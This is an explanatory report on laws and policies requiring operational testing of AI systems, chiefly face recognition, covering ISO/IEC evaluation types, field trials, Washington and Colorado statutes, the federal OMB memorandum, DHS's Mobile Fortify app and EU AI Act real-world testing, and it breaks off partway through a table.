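# Legal requirements to test AI systems in operational conditions, and how they are carried out

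## What it means to test a system in operational conditions

An operational test is a test of a system with its normal users, either in the setting where it is used or under conditions that reproduce that setting. Some laws and government policies require one before an AI system affects people, including in policing, medicine, road transport and weapons. Developers normally test a system on stored data first, because such tests are inexpensive and anyone can repeat them. But the results can be a poor guide to how the system performs on a street or in a hospital ward.

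In one example from face matching, the UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), tested NEC's NeoFace V4 algorithm on the same volunteers in two ways (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). Given still photographs, including selfies and casual outdoor snaps, the software ranked the right person first every time, out of about 178,400 reference images. On video from police cameras in busy streets, it recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks past. Matches in the street had to reach a minimum similarity score of 0.6, while the still searches had no minimum, but this difference explains very little of the gap. Only thirteen of roughly 4,000 still-photograph searches gave the right person a score below 0.653, so a minimum of 0.6 would have lowered the still-photograph result by a third of a percentage point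 at most. Nearly all of the 11-point gap must come from conditions in the video, where people were moving, some wore sunhats, and taller people in the crowds hid shorter ones.

### Three kinds of evaluation

The standard terms for this difference come from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795 divides performance tests into technology, scenario and operational evaluations. The definitions below come from Part 1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021).

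A **technology evaluation** runs one or more algorithms "offline", on samples collected earlier, away from the place of use. The testers control nearly everything. They give every algorithm the same images, know who is in each one, and can generate enough comparisons to measure very rare errors. The best-known tester is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has evaluated over 400 face recognition algorithms. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), NIST uses mugshots, visa photographs and border-kiosk images that outsiders cannot obtain.

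The method leaves out everything that happens before the image exists. NIST acknowledged this in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), attributing its low error rates to "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, make the same criticism of more recent benchmark scores, which run as high as 99.95%. They add that test databases are smaller than the populations some systems search, and that the people in them may not resemble the people on the street. Subtracting a fixed margin from a laboratory score does not give a field score either. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, found that blur, turned heads and low resolution reduced accuracy by different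 amounts for different demographic groups.

A **scenario evaluation** tests the whole system, camera included, with recruited participants in a prototype or simulated application. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ran one in 2017 because it wanted cameras that could photograph people inside moving cars. Its staff ran more than 570 test cases at an outdoor test lane in Virginia, tracking the time of day, the weather, hats, sunglasses, the number of passengers and the position of faces. In a staged test, testers can choose who wears a hat and then repeat the run without it. But participants know that they are in a test, and the test leaves out ordinary travel behavior, such as rushing to work or sleeping on the back seat.

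An **operational evaluation** measures a system in one specific place of use, with the people who actually pass through it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Anzalduas Technology Demonstration* (2022) describes the agency's trial at two lanes of the Anzalduas bridge in Texas. In the last month or so of the 152-day trial, 66,570 travellers drove through. The cameras photographed 76% of them, and about 81% of those photographs were usable, so the system had a usable photograph of about 62% of travellers. The software matched over 99% of the usable photographs that it compared with a picture on file. A test of the matching algorithm alone would have shown this high match rate but not how many travellers lacked a usable photograph.

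The DHS Office of Inspector General (2024), the watchdog for the agency's parent department, reported match rates of 99.7% at airports and 98.8% in pedestrian lanes, so the weak part was capture rather than matching. Officials blamed the low capture rate on glare, dirty windshields, door frames, and passengers who looked down, lay down or wore hats.

Testing in operational conditions is more realistic but gives testers less control. NIST's *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting* explains that in an operational evaluation the subjects, the environment and the system's design vary with ordinary use, and nobody holds them steady to make the test repeatable. The Texas capture rate rose from 42% to 76% because staff kept adjusting the cameras, so the final figure is for a tuned installation on one bridge. Results also vary from day to day. When the National Physical Laboratory's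 *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured another face matching product on video from London's Oxford Street, recognition was 84% for one sunny day in July and 91% for another a week later, when the street was busier. Different volunteers walked past on the two days, which may partly explain the difference.

Part 6 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2012) excludes vulnerability testing (deliberate attempts to defeat the system) from the scope of operational evaluation. A good field result is therefore no evidence that a system is hard to fool. ISO/IEC marked Part 6 for revision in March 2026.

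The three categories overlap. The Oxford Street video showed real crowds during real police deployments, but NPL classed its 2026 work as a technology evaluation because it ran the algorithm on recordings. Mansfield's 89% figure also came from recorded video, with no officer judging the alerts. Real data alone does not make a test operational. It also matters which parts of the real setting were present: the place, the population, the equipment, and the people who act on the output.

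### Error rates and the settings behind them

Live face matching needs four terms.

- The **watchlist** is the set of reference face images against which the system compares passing faces. Example: custody photographs of 10,000 wanted people.
- The **match threshold** is the similarity score above which the system raises an alert. Example: at a threshold of 0.6, a face that scores 0.58 against a watchlist image passes without an alert.
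- The **true positive identification rate (TPIR)** is the share of passes by people on the watchlist in which the system correctly identifies them. Example: if people on the list walk past 100 times and the system picks them out 89 times, TPIR is 89%.
- The **false positive identification rate (FPIR)** is the share of passes by people *not* on the watchlist that wrongly trigger an alert. Example: one false alert in 1,000 such passes is an FPIR of 0.1%.

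In the notation of the standard these are TPIR(*N*, *R*, *T*) and FPIR(*N*, *T*), where *N* is the number of people or images on the list, *R* the number of candidates the system returns and *T* the threshold. The letters matter, because a rate without its settings means very little. NPL's 2026 results, with a watchlist of 180,000 images, show how far the threshold alone can move both rates:

| Match threshold | TPIR | FPIR | False alerts in the test |
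|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

Raising the threshold spares innocent passers-by and lets more wanted people through. (Each vendor has its own scale, so 55 here and 0.6 for NEC are not comparable numbers.) The size of the watchlist matters too. As long as FPIR is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the list:

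FPIR(*c* × *N*, *T*) ≈ *c* × FPIR(*N*, *T*)

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) hardly changes. With a list of 18,000 images, a tenth of the size, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) expected about one false alert in 5,700 passes at threshold 55. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag about six people on a day when 35,000 walk by.

Medicine and road transport have their own terms for the conditions that a test has to match. The **intended use** of a medical device is the purpose, patients, users and setting for which a regulator authorises it. For example, if software is authorised to flag possible strokes on adult brain scans for a hospital radiologist, a trial on children's scans would test a different use. The **operational design domain** of an automated vehicle is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself,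 such as city streets below 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow. The vendor usually has a large say in how broadly the intended use or operational design domain is defined, and a narrower definition makes the test easier.

### Why correct answers are harder to establish in the field

To calculate either error rate, the tester must know who each person really was, which engineers call the ground truth. This is on file for stored images but mostly unknown for people in the street. When the system raises an alert, an officer can stop the person and check. When the system misses a wanted person, no alert prompts a check, so nobody learns of the miss. A police force that only counts its alerts can estimate how many were wrong, but it cannot calculate TPIR.

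Testing is easier at a border crossing, because every traveller hands over a document. Even there, when the system reports a mismatch between face and document, the software may be wrong or the traveller may be an impostor, and the system's log looks the same in both cases. NIST advises that operators can always count how often a system accepts or rejects people, but that they need additional observation or controls to turn those counts into error rates. One solution is to send known people through the crowd and log each pass, as the testers of the British police systems did. This works, but it makes the field test a little more like a staged one.

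### Who tests, and who pays

The same six roles recur, although one body may fill several of them. A legislator writes the duty to test, and a regulator enforces it. A vendor makes or sells the system, and a deployer, such as a police force, hospital or company, uses it. A tester carries out the test, and a funder pays the tester. In Mansfield's study, the deployers were two police forces, the Home Office paid, NPL tested, and the vendor, NEC, wrote a program to NPL's specification so that NPL could run its searches in bulk. Even a separate tester may need the vendor's help to get the product running.

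The cheapest arrangement is for the vendor to test its own product. The vendor knows the system best and can test it before anyone buys it, but also profits from a good result and normally decides what to publish.

Alternatively, the deployer can run the test, since it controls the site and has access to the real users, but it may also have an interest in a favourable result. In Texas, the border agency framed its objectives as yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system could photograph the occupants of arriving vehicles and compare them with pictures on file. It answered yes to each and concluded that "all stated objectives were successfully met", although its requirement was a photograph of every occupant. The inspector general used the same capture figures and found that the agency had been "unable to identify a viable camera solution", according to a comparison of the two documents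 by The Intercept (2024). Biometric Update reported in September 2025 that the inspector general still saw no working solution for vehicle lanes, and the agency planned another evaluation for fiscal year 2026, according to GovCIO Media (2025).

A deployer or vendor can also pay an outside laboratory to run the test, as British policing bodies paid the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The laboratory has expertise and some independence, but the client still chooses the product, the questions and often the sites.

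Finally, a public body can run tests itself, as NIST does. Police forces rely on such results. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that NIST's tests had already shown the British forces that their algorithm performed well, and that the field test was meant to find out how it performed in use. But a public body can test only the systems it receives. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) points out that some vendors never submit their software to NIST and that NIST does not test cloud services. It also objects that outsiders must trust NIST's figures on the basis of its reputation.

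An independent tester, in the ordinary sense, has no stake in the result. Each law defines independence differently, and some would accept a separate team inside the deployer's organisation.

### Where a duty to test comes from

A duty to test can come from several kinds of legal instrument, and the kind determines whom the duty binds and how easily it can be removed. A **statute** is an act of a legislature. It can bind both companies and agencies, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it. A ministry or agency makes a **regulation** under powers that a statute gives it. The regulation has the force of law, but the agency can rewrite it without a new vote in the legislature, and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers. In the European Union, however, a "regulation" may itself be the main legislation, in which case it functions like a statute.

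An **executive policy** is an instruction from the head of a government, or a central office, to the government's agencies. It is quick to issue and can be very detailed. However, it applies to private vendors only through their contracts with agencies, outsiders can seldom enforce it in court, and the next administration can withdraw it. A **settlement order** ends an authority's case against a company. It binds only that company, often for a fixed number of years, but it can prescribe tests in more detail than a general law would, with penalties for a breach. Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 19795 are voluntary until a law, contract or order refers to them.

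Permission to test is different from a duty to test, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve forms, conditions and a regulator. The law commonly forbids trying an unapproved device on patients or a driverless prototype on public roads, and a permit lifts that ban for a trial. A company that gets the permit but never runs the trial has broken no rule. Agencies also run tests they have no duty to run, and may need volunteers for them. In 2018, for example, U.S. Customs and Border Protection announced an earlier face-capture test at the Anzalduas crossing for travellers who chose to take part.

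A rule can require a deployer to measure a system's error rate without setting a limit on it. Under such a rule, a system with a bad result may lawfully go into use.

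## Finding out whether a test is required: United States rules for government agencies

Whether a US government agency must test an AI system in operational conditions depends on which government it belongs to. State and local agencies in Washington and Colorado must follow their state's statute on face recognition. Federal agencies must follow a memorandum from the White House budget office that covers nearly every kind of AI. Neither the statutes nor the memorandum applies to private companies, but a settlement order can impose a similar duty on a company, as the Federal Trade Commission's order did on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

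### Washington's duty to test

Washington passed its law in 2020, and it took effect on 1 July 2021. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, an agency that uses face recognition to make decisions with legal or "similarly significant" effects on people must test the system "in operational conditions" before deploying it in the context where it will be used.

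The duty covers software that identifies people, verifies who they are or tracks them persistently. It excludes face unlocking on phones and software that only blurs faces in a recording before its release. The relevant decisions are those about credit, housing, insurance, school enrolment, criminal justice, employment, health care and basic necessities, plus any that affect civil rights.

The hardest words to apply are "to make decisions". The better reading is that an agency with a human reviewer still has to test, because another section requires trained people to review this same class of decisions, with authority to change them. If human involvement took a use out of the class, that section would have nothing to apply to. A police department could still argue that its officers make the decisions, so it has no duty to test. Police usually treat a match as a lead, and the same law forbids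 them to use one as the sole basis for probable cause. The wording gives this argument some support, because the law elsewhere requires agencies to state whether a system is a "final or support decision system", while the testing duty mentions only making decisions.

The law is much less clear about what the agency has to do. It defines twelve terms, but not "operational conditions". It sets no minimum number of participants, no rule on who runs the test and no error rate that counts as a failure. An agency could walk ten employees past a camera on a quiet morning and plausibly claim that it had complied.

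The agency must also take reasonable steps to get the best quality results "by following all guidance provided by the developer". This makes sense because the vendor knows what image size and match threshold its product needs, and an agency that ignores the instructions may end up testing a badly configured system. But the rule also gives the vendor influence over the test. If the manual specifies even lighting and faces turned towards the camera, an agency that follows it will learn how the system performs in those conditions. That result is useful only if the agency keeps to the same conditions in daily use.

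Before any of this, the agency must write an accountability report, hold at least three community meetings and publish the final report at least ninety days before the system goes into use. The report must describe the agency's testing procedures, including how it will run operational tests "periodically", which implies more than one test. It does not have to include the test results, but it must give information on the rate of false matches and explain how the agency will deal with independently determined error rates above one percent.

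That figure is the closest the law comes to a performance standard, and it is a loose one. An agency that exceeds it has to offer an explanation but may continue. The law also doesn't specify what the one percent is measured against. If it means one percent of the people who walk past, a camera that sees 35,000 people in a day could raise 350 false alerts. If it means one percent of comparisons between two faces, checking a single passer-by against a watchlist of 10,000 images would produce about 100 false matches, which would make the system useless.

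### Independent tests through the vendor's interface

A separate section requires the agency to have its vendor provide a way for outsiders to test the system. The vendor can choose an application programming interface (a channel through which other software can send images and get results back) or some other technical means. It must allow "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups, defined by characteristics such as skin tone, gender, age or disability. If an independent test finds material unfair differences, the vendor has ninety days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them.

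Washington's law does not require anyone to run or pay for an independent test. A test through an interface will normally be a technology evaluation, which is likely to cover only the software and involve no camera, street or officer. The law allows an independent test in operational conditions, but it leaves the operational test to the agency itself.

The mitigation rule also requires the tester to disclose its method and data to the vendor in enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the whole test. This is fair to a vendor that wants to challenge a flawed finding, but it also gives the vendor the test images. The vendor could tune its algorithm to those faces and do well on a repeat of the test without improving much for anyone else. The agency can keep using the system during the ninety days, since the section does not suspend use.

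### Exemptions and enforcement in Washington

The law exempts several uses. The state's licensing department can run face matching on driving licences without testing under this chapter. State and local agencies are exempt when a federal regulation or order requires them to use a specific service, when they work in partnership with a federal agency to carry out a congressional mandate, and when they help a federal agency verify travellers at an airport or seaport. They must still report these federal uses to their city council or other supervising body. Systems already under contract on 1 July 2021 needed no accountability report until the contract came up for renewal. That exception does not mention testing, but a duty to test "prior to deploying" is hard to apply to a system already running.

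As it stood in September 2023, the chapter contained no fine, no regulator and no right for members of the public to sue. Oversight is mostly political. Accountability reports go to the city council, the port commission or, for state agencies, a technology board, and these bodies can ask the agency difficult questions. An agency must also tell defendants before trial that it used face recognition on them, so a defence lawyer could ask to see the operational test, but the chapter sets out no consequence if the agency never ran one.

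### The bill that would have required outside testers

A year earlier, the Washington State Legislature had considered a much stricter approach. *Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019) also used the phrase "under operational conditions", but it assigned the testing to independent third parties and attached consequences to the result.

| | 2019 bill | 2020 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests in operational conditions | Independent third parties | The agency |
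| Which systems | The five most common by market share | The one the agency plans to deploy |
| Result required | No statistically significant difference in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age | None |
| Who checks | The attorney general certifies the tests to the legislature | No one certifies; the agency reports its procedures to a supervising body |
| Remedies for a breach | Court orders, damages of at least $1,000, exclusion of evidence | None in the chapter |

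Agencies would have remained under existing restrictions on acquiring and using biometric systems until the attorney general had certified the tests, a task force of the state's academy of sciences had reported, and the legislature had passed a further law.

The bill's pass mark, "no statistically significant variation", was a poor one because the result depends heavily on the size of the test. If a system recognised 89% of one group and 86% of another, it would pass a test with 100 people in each group, because the difference would not be statistically significant, but it would clearly fail with 10,000 in each. A tester who wanted a pass could simply keep the test small. The bill was also vague about whose operational conditions it meant. A certificate for the five most popular products would show little about how one of them performed on a particular police department's cameras, which the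 2020 law at least asks the agency to find out.

Microsoft, a vendor with headquarters in Washington, had campaigned for a law more like the one that passed. *Facial recognition: It's time for action*, an essay its president, Brad Smith, published in December 2018, proposed requiring vendors to provide an application programming interface or other technical capability so that third parties could test their products for accuracy and bias. The 2020 law's main mechanism for independent testing is a clause with very similar wording, which leaves the choice of interface to vendors. The bill's main sponsor, state senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft at the time, and Smith publicly welcomed the law when the governor signed it, though none of this establishes who drafted the clause.

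### Colorado's exemption for vendors in NIST's programme

Colorado adopted the duty in 2022, in nearly the same words. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Use of facial recognition service* contains the same trigger, test "in operational conditions", instruction to follow the developer's guidance and ninety-day plan. It leaves out the rule that testers must give the vendor everything it needs to reproduce the test. An amendment to the bill, L.006, also added a subsection under which none of these requirements apply if the vendor takes part in NIST's continuing programme of face recognition tests, which are technology evaluations.

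To qualify for the exemption, a vendor must take part in NIST testing but does not need a minimum score. The exemption applies to the vendor, not the product, so the text does not require the agency to have bought the same algorithm that NIST tested. It removes both the agency's duty to test and the vendor's duty to provide an interface.

NIST's figures don't measure how software performs in operational conditions. An operational test is supposed to uncover gaps like the 11 points between NEC's results on still photographs and on British streets, but Colorado waives it for vendors whose software has been through a laboratory. There is a reasonable case for relying on NIST, because it has no product to sell and a small-town police department is unlikely to match its skill. Its figures would often be more informative about the algorithm than a careless local test.

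In Colorado, the duty to test still applies mainly to agencies whose vendors do not take part in NIST's programme. NIST has evaluated more than 400 algorithms, so most of the large suppliers probably do take part. Agencies that use those suppliers are still subject to the neighbouring sections on accountability reports, human review, training, record-keeping and limits on surveillance. An agency can therefore find out whether it must test by checking whether its vendor takes part in NIST's programme, without looking at its own cameras.

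### The federal memorandum

Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

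OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the movement of vehicles and robots, the identification of criminal suspects, and biometric identification by police or in publicly accessible spaces. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. An AI system can be high-impact whether or not a person signs off on its output.

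For high-impact AI, agencies must carry out pre-deployment testing and prepare plans for reducing risk that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". This is weaker than Washington's wording because an agency can base its expectations about the real world on a laboratory test, and a lawyer could read the sentence as requiring only the plans to reflect those expectations. A separate section of the memorandum, on procurement, encourages "testing in real-world conditions" where practicable but does not require it.

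The vendor can also end up running the test. When an agency has no access to the source code, model or data, Vought requires it to use other methods and suggests two. The agency can run the test itself by querying the service and observing the outputs, or it can give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. The section on procurement encourages agencies to make sure that vendors are not training their systems on the test data, which is harder to ensure when the agency sends them that data.

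Independent review comes later, when the agency completes the impact assessment required before deployment. A reviewer from the same agency who was not involved in developing the system must look for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official may proceed despite them. The rules do not require anyone outside the agency to examine the test itself.

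M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memorandum issued in March 2024 that used the categories "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the Biden-era guidance required impact assessments, real-world testing and independent evaluation before deployment. M-25-21 only encourages real-world testing. The 2024 memorandum also explicitly required agencies to assess differences in performance between demographic groups, which the 2025 one does not repeat, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). M-25-21 kept much of the rest, including impact assessments, monitoring, operator training and appeals.

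### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

One lawful way for an agency to keep using a high-impact system without a finished test is to run a pilot. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People affected should be able to opt out "when possible", and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of users or months.

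The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a specific system. To do so, the officer must find in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must tell OMB within thirty days, renew the certification each year and publish a summary.

Otherwise the agency had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. As written, this sanction is stronger than anything in Washington's law, but agencies must enforce it against themselves, with OMB monitoring them. The memorandum states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a person harmed by an untested system cannot rely on it as they could on a statute with a right to sue.

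### What agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs showed the most progress. It had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor reported full compliance for its single high-impact use. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its own inventory listed monitoring as still in development and the independent review as unfinished.

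Some agencies dealt with the deadline by reclassifying high-impact uses as not high-impact, which removed the duty to test them just as it fell due. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was not classed as high-impact in the first place.

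Five departments had neither posted an update nor replied: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than fifty days. Still, it had dealt with similar requirements under M-24-10. In December 2024, DHS (2024) reported that 24 of its 29 deployed uses that affected safety or rights already complied.

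DHS matters most here because its systems identify so many people. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS had decided that another 46 were not high-impact, rebutting OMB's presumption that they were. MeriTalk reported the same counts. DHS's own decisions therefore removed 46 of 97 potentially high-impact uses, nearly half, from the testing requirement.

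For most of the 46, DHS's reason was that the AI only supported a decision. One example is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants for immigration officers. DHS argued that an address is not a principal basis for any decision, and that officers check each lead. The memorandum allows this argument because it distinguishes between AI that is part of a decision process and AI that is the principal basis for the result. But an address can determine whose door officers knock on, and a wrong one affects whoever lives there. DHS's argument could also exempt a large share of police software, as it could in Washington.

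DHS published an update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that DHS had filled in most of the missing fields on risk management, but had also reclassified or retired several systems so that the requirements no longer applied to them. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk management entries it had previously completed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond. The only use that became high-impact was the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening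 tool.

Under the memorandum, agencies are supposed to retire a system that cannot meet the requirements. Returning a working system to pilot status is harder to defend, unless ICE also cut its use back to a limited scale and duration.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is the most contested of DHS's high-impact systems. Immigration agents use this phone app to identify people by photographing their faces, fingerprints or identity documents. ICE's app sends the images to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches with biographical details. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported that CBP uses NEC's matching technology, which DHS first confirmed in January 2026.

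*Mobile Fortify*, ICE's entry in the DHS inventory, lists the app as deployed, high-impact and in operation since 20 May 2025. Eight months after that date, ICE still listed pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". The impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process were also unfinished. In the field for potential impacts, ICE wrote that it would identify them during the impact assessment.

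Whether this was a breach is unclear, because the memorandum requires testing before deployment but gave agencies a year to document that they had done it. Mobile Fortify went into use about six weeks after the memorandum was issued. Agents could therefore use the app for about ten and a half months before the duty to discontinue took effect, and this delay weakened the requirement to test before deployment. Replacing M-24-10 had in effect restarted the compliance period.

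The entry also shows how part of a system can go untested when two agencies are involved. ICE stated that it "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models", which belong to CBP, and referred readers to CBP's own entry. This makes some sense for the algorithm, since the two agencies don't both need to test the same software. But CBP developed its matching for travellers at airports and border crossings, where people mostly stop and face a camera. ICE's agents hold up a phone in a street or a car park, at night or in the rain, to someone who may be frightened or turning away. CBP's trial at the Anzalduas bridge had already found that capturing an image can fail far more often than matching it. Measuring how often capture fails in ICE's conditions would require a test with ICE's agents and phones.

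In such a test, agents would photograph volunteers whose identities the testers knew, in the places and weather in which agents normally work. Some volunteers would have records in the databases and others would not. The testers would count how often the app named the right person, the wrong person or nobody, and how often an agent accepted a wrong name.

The size of the databases makes the wrong names a serious concern. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on more than 1.2 billion face images. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of Corsight's algorithm, a watchlist of 180,000 images and a threshold of 60 gave a false positive rate of 0.05%. A database of 1.2 billion is about 6,700 times larger. If false matches grew in proportion, each search for a person who was not in the database would return about three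 of them:

0.0005 × 6,700 ≈ 3.3

The calculation shows only that error rates from a police watchlist cannot be applied to a national one, and that someone has to measure them at the scale of actual use. It is not an estimate for Mobile Fortify, because NEC's algorithm is different, a search may cover only part of the database, and an operator would certainly set a higher threshold, which would cause more misses.

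The latest public information does not establish whether ICE finished its pre-deployment test of the app, or what the results were. In an update dated 12 June 2026, according to EconoTimes, DHS still listed the app as deployed and high-impact, and answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". It gave no error rate or monitoring results. FedScoop reported that, in the July update, DHS had generally completed its entries for high-impact uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had concluded in February that the January inventory contained the required information, but this finding was about the forms, not the testing. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency.

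A revised DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the waivers need no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Waivers must remain consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions on waiving a test, including the public summary and the yearly renewal, should still bind the department, though in practice this depends on the same officer who grants the waivers.

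Federal and state rules may soon apply to the same app. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a DHS document with plans to give local police face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. A police department in Washington State would normally have to test such an app in operational conditions before using it, but could claim the exemption for partnerships with a federal agency. A court might then have to decide whether immigration enforcement by local officers fulfils a "congressional mandate". In Colorado, a police department would not have to test the app if the vendor takes part in NIST's programme.

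## Testing in real-world conditions under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires vendors to test high-risk AI systems before selling them, but vendors can decide whether to test in the field. A vendor that chooses a field test needs a regulator's approval and usually the consent of the people involved. In Washington State, by contrast, an agency must test a face recognition system in operational conditions before deploying it.

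The Act applies directly to companies and public bodies in every member state. Two annexes determine most of what counts as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including identifying people by their faces at a distance, recruitment, education and access to essential services. Annex I lists product safety laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs outside assessment under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product. The Act calls the vendor the "provider", a term that also covers a public body that has a system built and uses it under its own name.

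### The duty to test

Article 9 of the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires vendors to test a high-risk system before it goes on sale or into use, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. The vendor of a face matching system might, for example, commit to a true positive identification rate of at least 85% and a false positive identification rate of at most 0.1%. The Act does not set such figures and requires only that they suit the system's intended purpose.

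Under Article 9, testing "may include" testing in real-world conditions, so field testing is optional. However, the Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use, and Article 10 requires test data to take account of the place and behaviour for which the vendor intends the system. A vendor of software for railway stations would therefore struggle to comply using only passport photographs, but recordings from a few stations would probably be enough.

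The Act requires vendors to monitor how their high-risk systems perform in the field throughout the systems' lifetime. This monitoring starts after the sale, when the systems are already affecting people. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan it.

### What counts as real-world testing

Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". The aim must be to gather reliable data and to check that the system complies with the Act.

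This definition excludes tests in a simulated setting. A vendor could test a system in a mock station, with people hired to walk through it, without approval under the Act, which exempts testing before sale unless it takes place in real-world conditions. Running an algorithm in a laboratory on video from a real street, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its Oxford Street recordings, probably falls outside the definition too, although data protection law still applies to the filming.

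A test that meets the Act's conditions does not count as selling the system or putting it into use. The main benefit for the vendor is that it can try an unfinished system on real people before completing the assessment the Act requires for a sale.

### Conditions for a field test

Only a provider or prospective provider may test a system in real-world conditions, alone or with deployers, and only before the system goes on sale or into use. A police force or an outside laboratory can do much of the work, but it cannot apply to run the test in its own name unless it counts as the provider.

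The vendor writes a plan covering the test's objectives, method, place, population, duration and monitoring, and sends it to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Under the amended text of *Article 60*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within thirty days, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A plan could therefore be approved without review if the authority is short of staff.

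The vendor must also register the test, but by default only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry. Tests for policing, migration and border control go into a separate non-public section of the register. A test may last six months, and the vendor can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before taking part. The vendor has to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, how to withdraw and how to have the system's output reversed or disregarded. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the vendor to delete their data. In law enforcement, the vendor can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the participants, and the vendor must delete their data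 afterwards.

Qualified staff from the vendor and any deployer must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A recruiter can easily ignore a score on a job application, but it is much harder to reverse a recommendation after a police officer has acted on it by stopping someone.

The market surveillance authority can inspect the test unannounced, demand changes to it, suspend it, or end it. The vendor must report serious incidents and is liable for damage under the ordinary rules. It must also tell the authority the final outcomes, but does not have to publish them.

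### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, extended permission for real-world testing to more products. It did not change the duty in Article 9, the definition in Article 3(57) or the consent rules in Article 61.

| High-risk systems | Field testing under the original Act | Field testing now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as face identification and recruitment | Article 60 | Article 60 |
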